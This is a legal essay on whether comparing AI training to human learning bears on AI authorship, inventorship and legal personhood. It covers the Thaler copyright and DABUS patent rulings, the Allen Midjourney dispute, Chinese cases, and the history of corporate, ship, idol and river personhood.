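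In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A ruling that separated the two in this way would depend on what OpenAI did with the articles at each stage, and little on whether the model had learned anything from them.

Appeals courts have said little on the subject so far. The Ross decision was the first American appeals ruling on it. When it was issued, the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California's federal courts, had not yet decided whether Alsup or Chhabria was right about competition.

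| Ruling | Use of the analogy | Weight in the result | What the court said about the AI system's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (California, June 2025) | Readers and an aspiring writer under the first factor; schoolchildren under the fourth | Dispensable under the first factor, more important under the fourth; none for the pirated books | No ruling on status; Anthropic is the user |
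| *Kadrey v. Meta* (California, June 2025) | Chhabria rejected it under both the first and fourth factors | None in Meta's favour; Meta won for lack of evidence of market harm | No ruling on status; the models are "tools" and Meta is the user |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Third Circuit, September 2026) | A footnote defines machine learning as a program learning a task from data | None in the court's summary of its reasons, which were direct competition and a similar purpose | The AI is a "software program"; Ross is the user |
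| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | OpenAI said its models reflect what they learned from all their training data | Did not help OpenAI, because the models had memorised the lyrics | OpenAI is responsible for the outputs |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (London, November 2025) | Smith described the weights as the product of learned patterns | The decisive finding was that the weights store no photographs | The question was whether the model is an "infringing copy" |

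## What the authorship and inventorship cases decide

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, asked the American courts to decide whether an AI system could be an author, a question no one put to a judge in the training cases. He had named his Creativity Machine as the author of a picture. He has also asked patent offices in many countries to accept another of his systems as an inventor, and he has lost almost everywhere.

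The judges' reasons determine whether those defeats block the move from treating AI as a learner to treating it as an author. If a court rejected an AI author because machines cannot create, a later finding that they can would weaken the ruling. But that finding would not affect a ruling based on the wording of a statute until a legislature amended the text.

### How the Copyright Act describes an author

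Thaler applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" in May 2019. He listed the Creativity Machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture. A district court upheld that decision in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in March 2025.

The Copyright Act doesn't define "author". Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, therefore worked out the meaning from what the Act provides about authors:

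- An author owns the copyright from the moment the work exists, so she must be able to own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- When an author dies, her widower, children or grandchildren inherit the power to cancel certain transfers of her copyright.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
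- The authors of a joint work must intend to merge their contributions. Millett commented, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything."

She contrasted these provisions with the ones on machines, which treat a computer or program as something that is owned and may need repair. The Act refers to an author's widow, which would make no sense if "author" could mean a machine.

Many human authors have no children or fixed home, and Millett accepted that no single item on the list is essential. Even the ability to own property has not always been necessary. Married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright when the law stopped them from owning the copyright. Millett concluded that the provisions, taken together, require an author to be human.

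That concession makes the ruling harder to avoid. If authorship depended on the capacity to own property, Congress could make AI systems eligible for authorship by letting them own property. On Millett's reading, an AI system would still not be an author even if Congress had made it a legal person for other purposes.

Millett also relied on history. The Copyright Office raised the question of computer authorship in a 1966 report to Congress and formally adopted the human-authorship rule in 1973. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is "an inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to. Its final report came out in 1978, two years after the Copyright Act, but Millett took it as evidence of what people generally believed when Congress passed the Act. She inferred that Congress had used "author" in the sense the Office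 already gave it.

The commission's description fits a modern image generator poorly. This does little to weaken Millett's reasoning, because she used the report to establish what a word meant in 1976, and later progress in computing cannot change what Congress meant then.

### Minds, incentives and Star Trek

Two of Millett's remarks concern what machines are. One is that they lack minds. In the other, she answers Thaler's complaint that the rule would discourage creative work. She wrote that machines "do not respond to economic incentives", so denying them copyright does the public no harm.

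Someone could challenge either remark with evidence about a particular system. The human-learning analogy would not provide that evidence, because a model can get better at predicting text without intending to collaborate with anyone or caring about royalties.

Millett acknowledged that people might one day build creative machines that do respond to incentives, and mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*. She thought there would be "time enough" for Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with them. On her reasoning, a machine with a mind would give legislators a reason to reconsider the rule but would not change what the current Act means.

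The district court's 2023 wording was easier to challenge with new evidence. AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* reports that the court required a work to have "an originator with the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor". A lawyer could argue that a model that turns thousands of books into new stories has that capacity, and could quote Alsup's comparison to an aspiring writer in support. But the court also called human authorship a "bedrock requirement", so proving capacity alone would not have been enough. Millett did not base her decision on capacity.

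### Work made for hire and the questions left open

American law can treat a company as the author of what its employees write. Thaler argued from this that authors need not be human, and that he should count as the author of the picture because the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee.

Millett relied on the word "considered", because the Act provides that an employer "is considered the author" of such a work, not that the employer is the author. As she read it, a human first creates the work, and the law immediately passes the author's status to the employer. A company's copyright therefore requires a human creator, and Thaler had told the Office that his picture had none. Goodwin's *DC Circuit Holds That AI Cannot Be an Author Under Copyright Law* (2025) describes this as closing a back door to protection for purely machine-made work.

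The court left several questions open:

- It did not decide whether the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", itself requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not extend copyright to AI authors by amending the Act.
- It did not decide whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine. He had given up that argument before the Copyright Office.
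- It did not decide how much an AI system may contribute before a human user stops being the author.

The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2025, and Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, he asked whether works that an AI system produces without a traditional contribution from a human author "can be copyrighted". He still claimed the copyright for himself, and his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* relied on work made for hire and on accession, the principle that whoever owns a thing owns what it produces.

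IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, urged the justices not to hear the case. They declined it without comment on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) notes in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

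The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case does not endorse the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and other appeals courts remain free to disagree with it. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* therefore puts it too strongly in calling the refusal "a final nail in the coffin". Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, more cautiously calls it the end of the road "at least for now". However, no appeals court has ruled otherwise, and the Seventh Circuit held in 2011, in a case about a wildflower garden, that authors must be human.

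A victory for Thaler would have given the Creativity Machine little more than its name on a certificate. Thaler's application separated authorship from ownership from the start, so he would have owned the copyright and brought any lawsuit over it. The fear that the machine itself might sue assumed that the author would also be the owner.

### Registering works made with AI

People can register works they made with AI despite the human-authorship rule. Under the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and briefly describe what a human contributed. The registration covers only the human contribution.

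Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with the image generator Midjourney, entering hundreds or thousands of prompts. The US Copyright Office registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. It added that edits to individual pictures could also qualify for protection.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) sets out the principles behind this practice. Using AI to remove a crowd from a film scene or to suggest an outline for a novel does not affect the author's rights. An author also keeps her copyright in any of her own work that remains visible in the output, such as a drawing she fed into an image generator. But with current systems, prompts alone do not make a user the output's author, because the system determines most of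 what appears in it.

People who sent comments to the Office disagreed about whether detailed prompts can make a user the author. Matthew Sag, joined by the law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman, repeated his view that they can if they are detailed enough. The Authors Guild replied that the results are too unpredictable for a user to show the control that authorship requires. Universal Music compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it.

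The Office's view on prompts could change with the technology, which it has promised to keep watching. If a system followed instructions exactly, its user would have a stronger claim to be the author, and the system would look more like a tool.

Since the 1960s, the US Copyright Office has asked whether a person or a machine "actually conceived and executed" the literary, artistic or musical elements of a work, which assumes that a machine could do so. If a machine did, the Office leaves the material unprotected, and anyone may copy it. Under this practice, evidence that an AI system is creative reduces the amount of material under copyright and does not give the system any rights.

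### Jason Allen and his 624 prompts

Jason Allen is challenging this practice in a federal court in Colorado. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. He had made it with Midjourney, entering prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced a grid of four pictures for each prompt, and Allen chose among them and requested variations until he had one he liked. He then touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

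The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to the picture Midjourney had generated. He refused and sued in September 2024. He argues that an author may use a machine, citing the Supreme Court's 1884 decision in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, which upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

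The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) answers that Allen made no choices of that kind. It cites pictures Midjourney produced for other users. A request for a white bunny "with low ears" produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Twelve attempts at "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different green owls. Midjourney warns in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and that the system "does not understand grammar, sentence structure, or words like humans". Allen's prompts are not in evidence because he declined to reveal them, saying that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick.

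Allen's effort does not help him, since American copyright protects original expression, not hard work. The government also sees no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. It sets aside newer models, available since early 2025, that let a user revise a picture step by step in plain English. A win for the government might therefore not settle cases involving those models.

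The brief likens prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist", which compares Midjourney with a human artist rather than a human reader. A collector who tells a painter what she wants and rejects several attempts is not the author of the painting, and on this view Allen was in the collector's position.

If Allen was the collector, Midjourney was the painter, and in ordinary copyright law the painter is the author. The brief quotes the Supreme Court's definition of an author as the "person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression", then says that Midjourney "translated his instructions into expressive elements". Midjourney falls outside that definition only because of the word "person" and the human-authorship rule behind it. The brief is consistent, because it defends that rule at length, but critics could make the same complaint here as about *Bartz*, that the machine's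 creativity counts only against human claims.

The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the case by the end of September 2026. The case was still pending when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared on 28 May.

### Chinese courts and the user's choices

Some Chinese courts have protected pictures much like Allen's. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*, in which Liu had posted online, without permission, a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion. Li had chosen the prompts, set their order, adjusted the settings and revised the picture until he was satisfied. The court held that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgment. It recognised him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan.

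The Beijing court also considered the comparison with a commissioned artist and rejected it. A commissioned painter has a will of her own and puts her own choices into the picture. The court reasoned that current AI models have no free will and are not legal subjects, so the only candidate for authorship is the person using the model as a tool.

Earlier, in 2019, a court in Shenzhen had similarly protected a stock market report generated by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, and credited the Tencent staff who had selected the data and designed the templates. But a court in Zhangjiagang denied protection to a woman who had used Midjourney to design butterfly-shaped chairs, because she could not show enough creative choices of her own.

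American officials and Chinese judges disagree about how much a user controls an AI-generated picture, and whether anyone owns the copyright depends on the answer. Neither approach gives the AI system any rights.

### DABUS in the patent courts

Thaler's patent applications concern DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), an AI system that he says came up with a food container and a flashing emergency light without a human inventor. From 2018 he applied for patents on both in many countries, naming DABUS as the inventor and asking for the patents to go to himself. Lawyers led by Ryan Abbott, who also argued the copyright appeal in Washington, helped with the applications.

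The American case was the simplest. The US Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the invention. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Judge Leonard Stark of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held that "individual" means a human being. The Supreme Court had already read the word that way in another statute, and the Patent Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself". Stark declined to discuss the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Inventors must also swear that they believe they are the original inventor. Stark did not decide whether an AI system can hold beliefs, but he observed that nothing in the evidence showed that one can, and that Thaler had made the statement on DABUS's behalf. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* notes that the Supreme Court refused to hear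 that case as well.

In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Thaler. Lord Kitchin held that under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human being, and that DABUS was not a person at all. Thaler also argued that he owned DABUS's inventions as a farmer owns a calf born to his cow. Kitchin answered that this principle applies to physical things, not ideas for inventions. He emphasized that he was interpreting an existing statute, not deciding whether the law should protect what machines devise. He said the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

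The only judgment in Thaler's favour came from Australia. In July 2021 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court noted that the Australian statute does not define "inventor". He reasoned that the word can describe a person or thing that invents, just as "dishwasher" can describe a person or a machine. He asked why our own creations could not also create, and saw no reason to exclude AI systems.

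Beach came closer than any other judge to treating an AI system as a creator in law. He accepted DABUS as an inventor but did not take the next step in the argument, from author to owner. Under the Australian statute only a person can receive a patent, and Beach held that Thaler could take the rights because he owned and controlled DABUS.

Five judges of the same court reversed his decision in April 2022. They traced the rules on who may receive a patent through Australian and English law and concluded that an invention has to come from the mind of a natural person. They also regretted that the case had proceeded on the agreed assumption that DABUS was the inventor, since nobody had examined whether Thaler's own part in building and running it made him the inventor. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

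South Africa granted Thaler a patent in July 2021 with DABUS named as the inventor. The South African office checks only that an application is formally complete, and no official or judge there gave reasons for accepting a machine as an inventor. The grant, which supporters called a breakthrough, therefore has little value as a precedent.

Later rulings have mostly followed the same pattern, with some courts pointing out an easier route for the applicant:

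- In December 2021 a board of appeal at the European Patent Office held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity.
- In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that only a human being can be an inventor. It let Thaler name himself, with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.
- In January 2025 Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected DABUS and left the question of AI inventions to the legislature.
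- In June 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court also rejected DABUS but allowed Thaler to appear as the inventor.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has moved in the same direction. Its February 2024 guidance required a human to have contributed significantly to each claimed invention, using a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and asks only whether a human conceived the invention, meaning that the person formed a definite and complete idea of it. The test for joint inventors does not apply to one person working with an AI system, because the system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor.

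The new approach makes patents easier to get for people who use AI, as long as they can honestly say that the idea was theirs. It also means that the Office does not have to consider what the AI system did, even when it is unclear whether the person conceived the invention, as with a chemist who asks a model for a promising molecule and recognises its value.

### Wording, status and minds

Of these decisions, *Thaler v. Vidal* is the hardest for the human-learning analogy to affect. Stark relied on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual," and no evidence about learning can make a computer an individual in that sense. Congress could change the definition in a sentence. Kitchin's judgment and most of Millett's also rely on statutory wording, but Congress might be unable to change the copyright rule if the Constitution also requires a human author.

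The European Patent Office's reason, and Millett's point about owning property, also count against the argument from reader to plaintiff. That argument treats authorship as a route to rights, but the board requires an inventor to have legal capacity first. An AI system would have to be a legal person before anyone could recognise it as an inventor, and its way of learning would not help it become a legal person.

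Reasons based on what machines are like leave more room for a different outcome if the technology changes. The district court's "capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor", Millett's remark about minds and the Beijing court's remark about free will are all factual claims, and the Beijing court limited its claim to the present stage of the technology. The Australian appeal judges' reference to the mind of a natural person is only partly a factual claim about machines, because a machine with a mind would still not be a natural person.

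Even here the analogy helps less than it first appears to. A system can learn, in the Third Circuit's sense of improving at a task through examples, without having intentions or a will. Learning most directly undermines the 1978 commission's belief that a computer does only what a person directs it to do, but the government's own evidence about the disobedient bunnies undermines that belief just as well.

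Millett, writing three months before Alsup's order, did not compare training with human learning. The government's brief in Allen's case does not mention the order, although it came almost seven months later. The brief discusses training data only to show that the data, together with random noise, shaped Allen's picture more than his prompts did.

The Beijing court did compare the model to a human learner. In explaining how Stable Diffusion works, it wrote that the model functions like a person who has acquired abilities and skills through learning, and that the model draws the lines and fills in the colours on a human's behalf. The court nevertheless held that the model was a tool and that Li was the author, as one would expect on the tool view, even though the comparison might have been expected to favour the machine most in an authorship case.

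The litigants in Colorado have little reason to follow that example. Allen's claim depends on Midjourney being an instrument like a camera, and it weakens the more Midjourney resembles a trained artist. The Copyright Office could use that resemblance against him, but just over three months after publishing its conclusions on authorship, it issued a report rejecting the comparison between training and human learning.

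## How corporations and other non-humans became legal persons

Corporations own copyrights and patents although they have no minds. Anyone who wants rights for AI systems can cite corporations as an example, as Forrest does when she notes that the law has already given personhood to "fictional corporate entities". If judges made corporations legal persons by comparing them with people, they might one day grant personhood to an AI model after comparing it with a human reader.

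Two centuries of American cases offer a way to check this. The relevant facts in each case are which right the corporation gained, whether the judges gave that right to the corporation itself or to the people behind it, and whether the corporation was already a legal person before anyone compared it to a human.

### The Bank of the United States

Congress founded the Bank of the United States in February 1791. Section 3 of its charter made the shareholders "a corporation and body politic" until March 1811. The corporation could own up to $15 million of property, sue and be sued, and make its own by-laws. It could not trade in ordinary goods or charge more than 6 percent interest on loans.

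Thomas Jefferson thought that Congress had no power to create a corporation. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary, answered in his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank* that the federal government was sovereign within its own field and so could create corporations to carry out its work. They disagreed about who could create a corporation, but neither thought the answer depended on how closely a bank resembles a human being.

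Georgia taxed the bank's Savannah branch in 1805, and the bank refused to pay. State officers entered the branch and took two boxes, each holding $1,000 in silver. The bank sued them in federal court. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between "citizens" of different states. Adam Winkler, a law professor at UCLA, calls this the first corporate rights case to reach the Supreme Court (*The Long History of Corporate Rights*, 2018).

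The officers' lawyer, Philip Barton Key, argued that a corporation "has no analogy to a natural person". He said it never dies, cannot commit treason, and cannot be a citizen because it owes allegiance to no one. The trial judge had largely agreed. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, he found the bank's officials "so totally sunk in their corporate state of existence" that their own citizenship was irrelevant.

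In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted most of Key's premise but ruled for the bank. He wrote that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen", but held that the real dispute was between the bank's members, who were citizens, and the Georgia officers. The members could therefore use the federal courts under their corporate name.

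Marshall had a closer analogy in English cases where judges had counted corporations as "inhabitants" of a town so that the town could tax their land. He admitted that these cases gave more support to treating the corporation itself as a citizen than to looking to its members. He still chose to look to its members, relying on an English case in which judges had done the same.

Marshall also read the bank's charter narrowly. The bank argued that a power to sue "in courts of record, or any other place whatsoever" must include the federal courts. Marshall replied that these words only let it appear as a corporation in courts that could already hear the case. When Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, it expressly allowed that bank to sue in the federal circuit courts, and the Supreme Court upheld that grant in *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824).

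### Dartmouth College and the separate person

A royal charter made Dartmouth College a corporation in 1769. New Hampshire tried to take control of it by raising the number of trustees to 21, letting the governor appoint the new ones, and adding a board of 25 overseers. The trustees argued that the charter was a contract, and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the college's trustees won it protection from a legislature that wanted to rewrite its charter. Chief Justice Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties that its charter gives it, expressly or as incidents of its existence. But the interests he protected belonged to people. Donors had given money on the understanding that trustees of their own choosing would run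 the college. The donors no longer had any legal interest in the property, so the corporation had to stand in for them.

Marshall once compared the college with a human being. He reasoned that a private tutor whom parents hire to teach their children does not become a public official, so a corporation that does the same work for private donors does not become part of the government either. He used the comparison to help decide how the state could treat a corporation that had existed for fifty years, not to explain how the corporation had come to exist.

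Both sides of the present dispute could quote Marshall's definition of a corporation. If a corporation is a "mere creature of law", a legislature could presumably create an artificial person with software in charge. But an entity that has only the properties its charter confers has none without a charter. Either side should take care not to separate the definition from the argument around it. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) acknowledges that scholars of corporate rights, its own author included, have found "talismanic meaning" in these two sentences.

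States responded to the decision by reserving the power to amend or repeal the charters they granted. A legislature that creates a legal person can keep some control over it if it reserves that power at the start.

Twenty years later, in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the Supreme Court treated corporations strictly as persons separate from their shareholders and denied them the protection that the Constitution gives to citizens who do business in other states. The shareholders had that protection as individuals. But the Court reasoned that if the bank could claim it through them, they would also have to answer personally for the bank's debts, and the corporation would lose its main attraction.

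According to Winkler, corporations have tended to win broader rights when judges looked at their members than when judges treated the corporation as a separate person, which runs against the popular complaint about corporate personhood. The pattern has exceptions. In 1844, for example, the Court overruled *Deveaux* and made a corporation a citizen of the state that chartered it. This made it easier for corporations to get into federal court. Under Marshall's method, a single shareholder from the opponent's state was enough to keep a case out, and by then shareholders often came from many states.

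### A case about fences

The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause, which Forrest would invoke for AI systems, dates from 1868, just after the Civil War. The clause protects "any person," and a tax dispute in California made it urgent to settle whether that included corporations. Under the state's constitution, a farmer with land worth $10,000 and a $4,000 mortgage paid tax on $6,000, but a railroad that crossed county lines paid tax on the full value of its line, however large its mortgage. The Southern Pacific Railroad, which had mortgaged its property for more than $32 million, refused to pay.

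Justice Stephen Field ruled for the railroad company in 1882, while sitting as a trial judge in *The Railroad Tax Cases*. The counties argued that the Fourteenth Amendment was meant to protect formerly enslaved people. Field answered that its wording was general, and that it would be "a most singular result" if people lost its protection when they formed a corporation. He reasoned that the company's property was in fact its shareholders' property, so an unfair tax on the company was an unfair tax on them. He wrote that courts look past "the name of the artificial being" to the people behind it. He limited his ruling to property.

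The Supreme Court never decided the appeal in that case. Roscoe Conkling, who argued it for the railroad, had helped draft the amendment and told the justices that its drafters chose the word "person" to cover corporations. In Adam Winkler's view, Conkling misled the justices (*Don Franzen Talks with Adam Winkler on the Corporate Civil Rights Movement*, interview, 2018).

A similar dispute reached the Court in 1886. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices did not wish to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, adding, "We are all of opinion that it does." The justices then decided the case on other grounds. In his opinion, which the campaign group Reclaim Democracy! reprints as *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012), Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the whole tax assessment was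 void. State officials had included the fences beside the track, at $300 a mile, though only county officials could tax them, and nobody could separate that amount from the rest of the assessment. Harlan wrote that the Court should not decide the constitutional questions unless it had to.

The official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* opens with a headnote stating that the corporations "are persons within the intent of the clause". A headnote is a court employee's summary and has no legal force. According to the same report, the Court "passed by" the constitutional questions. A few years later, Justice Field cited the case as though it had settled them, and other judges followed. Reclaim Democracy!, which deplores the result, concedes that the missing opinion stopped mattering once the justices relied on the case.

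A remark that no lawyer argued over, and that played no part in the result, became the standard citation for a constitutional right. This is the best historical evidence for people who worry about Judge Alsup's comparison of a language model to an aspiring writer. Corporations relied on the right heavily. Winkler counts 312 Supreme Court cases on corporations' Fourteenth Amendment rights between 1868 and 1912, and 28 on the rights of African Americans.

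But Waite's remark had advantages that Alsup's lacks. Waite spoke for the whole Supreme Court and answered the question for which later judges cited him, and Field had already written a full argument for the same conclusion. Alsup spoke for one trial court, and a judge who used his comparison to support AI personhood would be applying it to a question Alsup never considered. Most importantly, the Southern Pacific Railroad was a legal person long before Waite spoke. The question in its case was whether an existing legal person counted as a "person" in one clause of the Constitution.

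### Speech and religion

For a time the Supreme Court gave corporations property rights but not what Winkler calls liberty rights, such as freedom of conscience. In 1907 it held that a corporation had no constitutional right to turn away an unwanted customer. Winkler told Franzen that corporations began to gain liberty rights in the 1930s, when newspaper companies won protection for freedom of the press.

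Another change came from the consumer movement. In 1976 a group founded by Ralph Nader won a challenge to a Virginia ban on advertising prescription drug prices. The group had argued that the First Amendment protects people who want to hear information, whoever the speaker is. Companies later used the precedent against warning labels and disclosure rules.

The Court relied on the same theory in *Citizens United* (2010), which gave corporations the right to spend money on elections as freely as individuals can. It described a corporation as an association of citizens who do not lose their right to speak by joining together. Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring, wrote that the First Amendment's text "offers no foothold for excluding any category of speaker". A lawyer for an AI system could quote that line in the system's favor, but the categories Scalia went on to list were individuals and kinds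 of groups of individuals.

*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) concerned a chain of craft shops whose owners objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives through the company's health plan. The Court excused the company under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a federal statute that protects "a person's exercise of religion". Under another statute, which defines common words used throughout federal law, "person" normally includes corporations. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that when the law extends rights to corporations, "the purpose is to protect the rights of these people", meaning the shareholders, officers and employees.

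Critics of both decisions raise the serious objection that the people behind a company already had these rights and could have used them in their own names and with their own money. The objection also shows how little the decisions' reasoning supports rights for a language model, which has no members whose faith or opinions it could assert in court. Its developer has shareholders, but any rights that courts derived from them would belong to the developer.

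The theory based on listeners' rights, which Character.AI also used to defend its chatbots, is the exception. It does not require a person behind the speech, but the right would still belong to the listener.

### What the charter supplied

In all these cases a government had created the corporation, or had authorised people to create it, before judges extended its rights. American states chartered about 300 businesses in the last two decades of the eighteenth century, usually one at a time and often to build a bridge or run a ferry. In 1882 Field noted that any five people could form a corporation in California for any lawful business, and that the United States had some 30,000 corporations. Legislatures no longer considered each application, but they still set the requirements for incorporation and decided what it granted.

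A few very old English corporations, including the City of London, had no charter to show. According to William Blackstone's eighteenth-century treatise on English law, lawyers presumed that the king had once granted a charter and that it had since been lost. London's status as a corporation therefore rested on a presumed royal grant, not on any resemblance to a person.

The charter of the Bank of the United States settled practical matters that a comparison with a person leaves open. In it, Congress gave the bank a name, a list of powers, an expiry date and 25 directors to act for it. If the bank issued too much debt, the directors who had agreed to it were personally liable. A judge who declared Claude a legal person would have to settle all of this without a charter, including who could speak for Claude, what money it had to pay its debts, and whether the person was the model's weights,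 one running copy or the whole service.

Analogy alone did not make the corporation a legal person, but it did help expand corporate rights afterwards. Marshall wrote that a corporation has only the properties its charter confers, and no charter mentioned equal protection or election spending, yet courts later extended constitutional protections to corporations in both areas. Those who expect the human-learning analogy to lead toward personhood therefore still have a reasonable case. On their view, the danger is a modest first statute, perhaps one that lets an AI system hold money for a single purpose. Judges could then expand that status case by case, drawing on earlier remarks that models learn like readers.

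Defenders of the tool view can answer that judges mostly expanded corporate rights for the sake of human members, whom an AI system lacks. When judges considered the corporation alone, as in *Bank of Augusta*, they tended to recognize only what the legislature had granted. I don't think this history justifies confidence on either side about what courts will do in the distant future, but the tool view fits the record better for now, because no American legislature has passed even a modest first statute granting legal capacities to AI systems.

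### Ships, idols and a river

Corporations are groups of people, so they may be a poor guide to things that are not. The law has also given some form of legal status to ships, religious images and a river, and in two of these cases judges granted that status without a charter.

American courts let a person with a claim against a ship sue the ship itself. In 1868 the Supreme Court held the steamship *China* liable for sinking another vessel, although the fault lay with a harbour pilot whom New York law had required the owners to take on board. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, called a ship "the most living of inanimate things" and said he thought such rules had been shaped by an ancient habit of blaming the object that did the damage. He also saw that the rule had survived because the owner might be in another country and the ship might be the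 only property within reach that could satisfy the claim.

Comparing ships to living beings seems to have helped give them a legal status. A ship can be held liable, but it cannot own cargo or decide on its own repairs, and its owner usually appears in court to defend it. England's highest court decided in 1997 that the owners had been the real defendants all along. If the law treated AI systems like ships, their first legal status might be that of something a victim can seize and sell.

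Indian law treats a Hindu idol as a legal person that can own land and bring a lawsuit, with a human manager, the *shebait*, acting for it. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India, heard a Calcutta family's dispute over whether one member could move the family's idol to his own house. It treated the idol as a legal person with its own interests in the matter and directed that someone with no stake in the dispute represent it. In 2019 the Supreme Court of India awarded a bitterly contested site at Ayodhya to the deity Ram Lalla, but refused to recognise the land itself as a legal person.

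No legislature created these persons, so they come closest to being an exception to the charter-first pattern. Worshippers also treat the deity somewhat like a living guest, waking, feeding and dressing it. The judges were giving effect to this established religious practice and protecting property that donors had set aside for the deity, and they did not ask whether the image could think or learn. The 2019 judgment explains the idol's legal personality as a means of preserving the donor's purpose and the interests of worshippers. A community that had cared for an AI system for generations and left it land could make a similar argument, but a copyright ruling about training could not create that history of care or the gift of land.

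New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, under the name Te Awa Tupua. The statute describes the river as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea. The change was part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river, who regard it as an ancestor and had pursued their claims since the nineteenth century. The river now owns the parts of its bed that the Crown formerly owned. Two people act for it, one chosen by the government and one by the tribes.

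Parliament gave the river rights in order to settle a historical wrong and to give legal form to a relationship that the tribes already recognised. The example helps advocates of AI rights in one way, since it proves that a legislature may create a legal person with no human members and no mind. But the river is very unlike a human reader, and its rights did not depend on any resemblance to one, so the human-learning analogy plays no part in the case for its personhood.

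### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Parliament came closer than any other major legislature to proposing legal personhood for machines. In February 2017 it voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Ehrett quotes the resolution as saying that these robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

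The Parliament based its reasoning partly on learning, observing in the resolution that robots able to learn from experience and take "quasi-independent" decisions were becoming less like simple tools. This may be the clearest case of an official body treating machine learning as a reason to consider legal personhood. The Parliament feared that if a robot learned its behaviour after leaving the factory, an injured person might be unable to trace the harm to a mistake by the manufacturer. This concern was unrelated to reading or creativity.

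Supporters saw electronic personhood as a financial arrangement. A robot's makers and users would pay into a fund in its name, and a victim could claim against the fund without proving who was at fault. Companies already work much like this, and people don't think of them as suffering when they pay.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics criticized the idea in an open letter in 2018. They thought it exaggerated what robots could do, and they argued that the corporation was a false precedent because human beings represent and direct a corporation. Ehrett asks how a robot could be responsible for anything if it cannot feel discomfort or frustration. That objection matters for punishment but much less for compensation, which requires only money.

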